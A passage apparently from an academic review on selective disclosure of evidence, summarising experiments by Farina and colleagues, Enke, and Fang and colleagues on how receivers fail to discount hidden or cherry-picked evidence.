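When N equals K, the source can hide evidence but has no larger pool to choose from. As N grows, even very favourable evidence becomes less informative. With the coin from earlier sections, a head has a likelihood ratio of 2 if the source saw one flip, but only 1.02 if it saw ten and would show a head whenever it had one.

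Receivers became more sceptical as N, the amount of evidence the source had, rose, but their guesses were too high in all six versions of the experiment. They made errors of similar size about hidden evidence and selected evidence, and did better when the source had not selected the evidence. Overall, selection distorted their guesses more than hiding did, because sources selected evidence much more often. Receivers knew N, so underestimating it can't explain their errors.

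Some trust was justified because a minority of sources held back flattering evidence when the true state was low, which made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues also note that a law requiring sources to show K pieces of evidence would change little when N is large, because nearly all sources already do so.

Benjamin Enke's experiments suggest why selection is hard to correct for. Many participants used the average of the numbers they saw as their estimate of the average of all the numbers. Many of them seem not to have thought of the missing numbers at all. Farina and colleagues likewise find that a simple form of naivety can explain their receivers' errors.

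More suspicion would not help with every source. In the computer simulations by Fang and colleagues described earlier, vigilance protected listeners from persuaders but made them learn more slowly. Fang and colleagues give the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A vigilant listener would wonder why she didn't say "most", just as a suspicious judge in the Stick Contest wonders why a contestant didn't show a longer stick. The simulations show what such a listener could gain, but not whether people listen this way.
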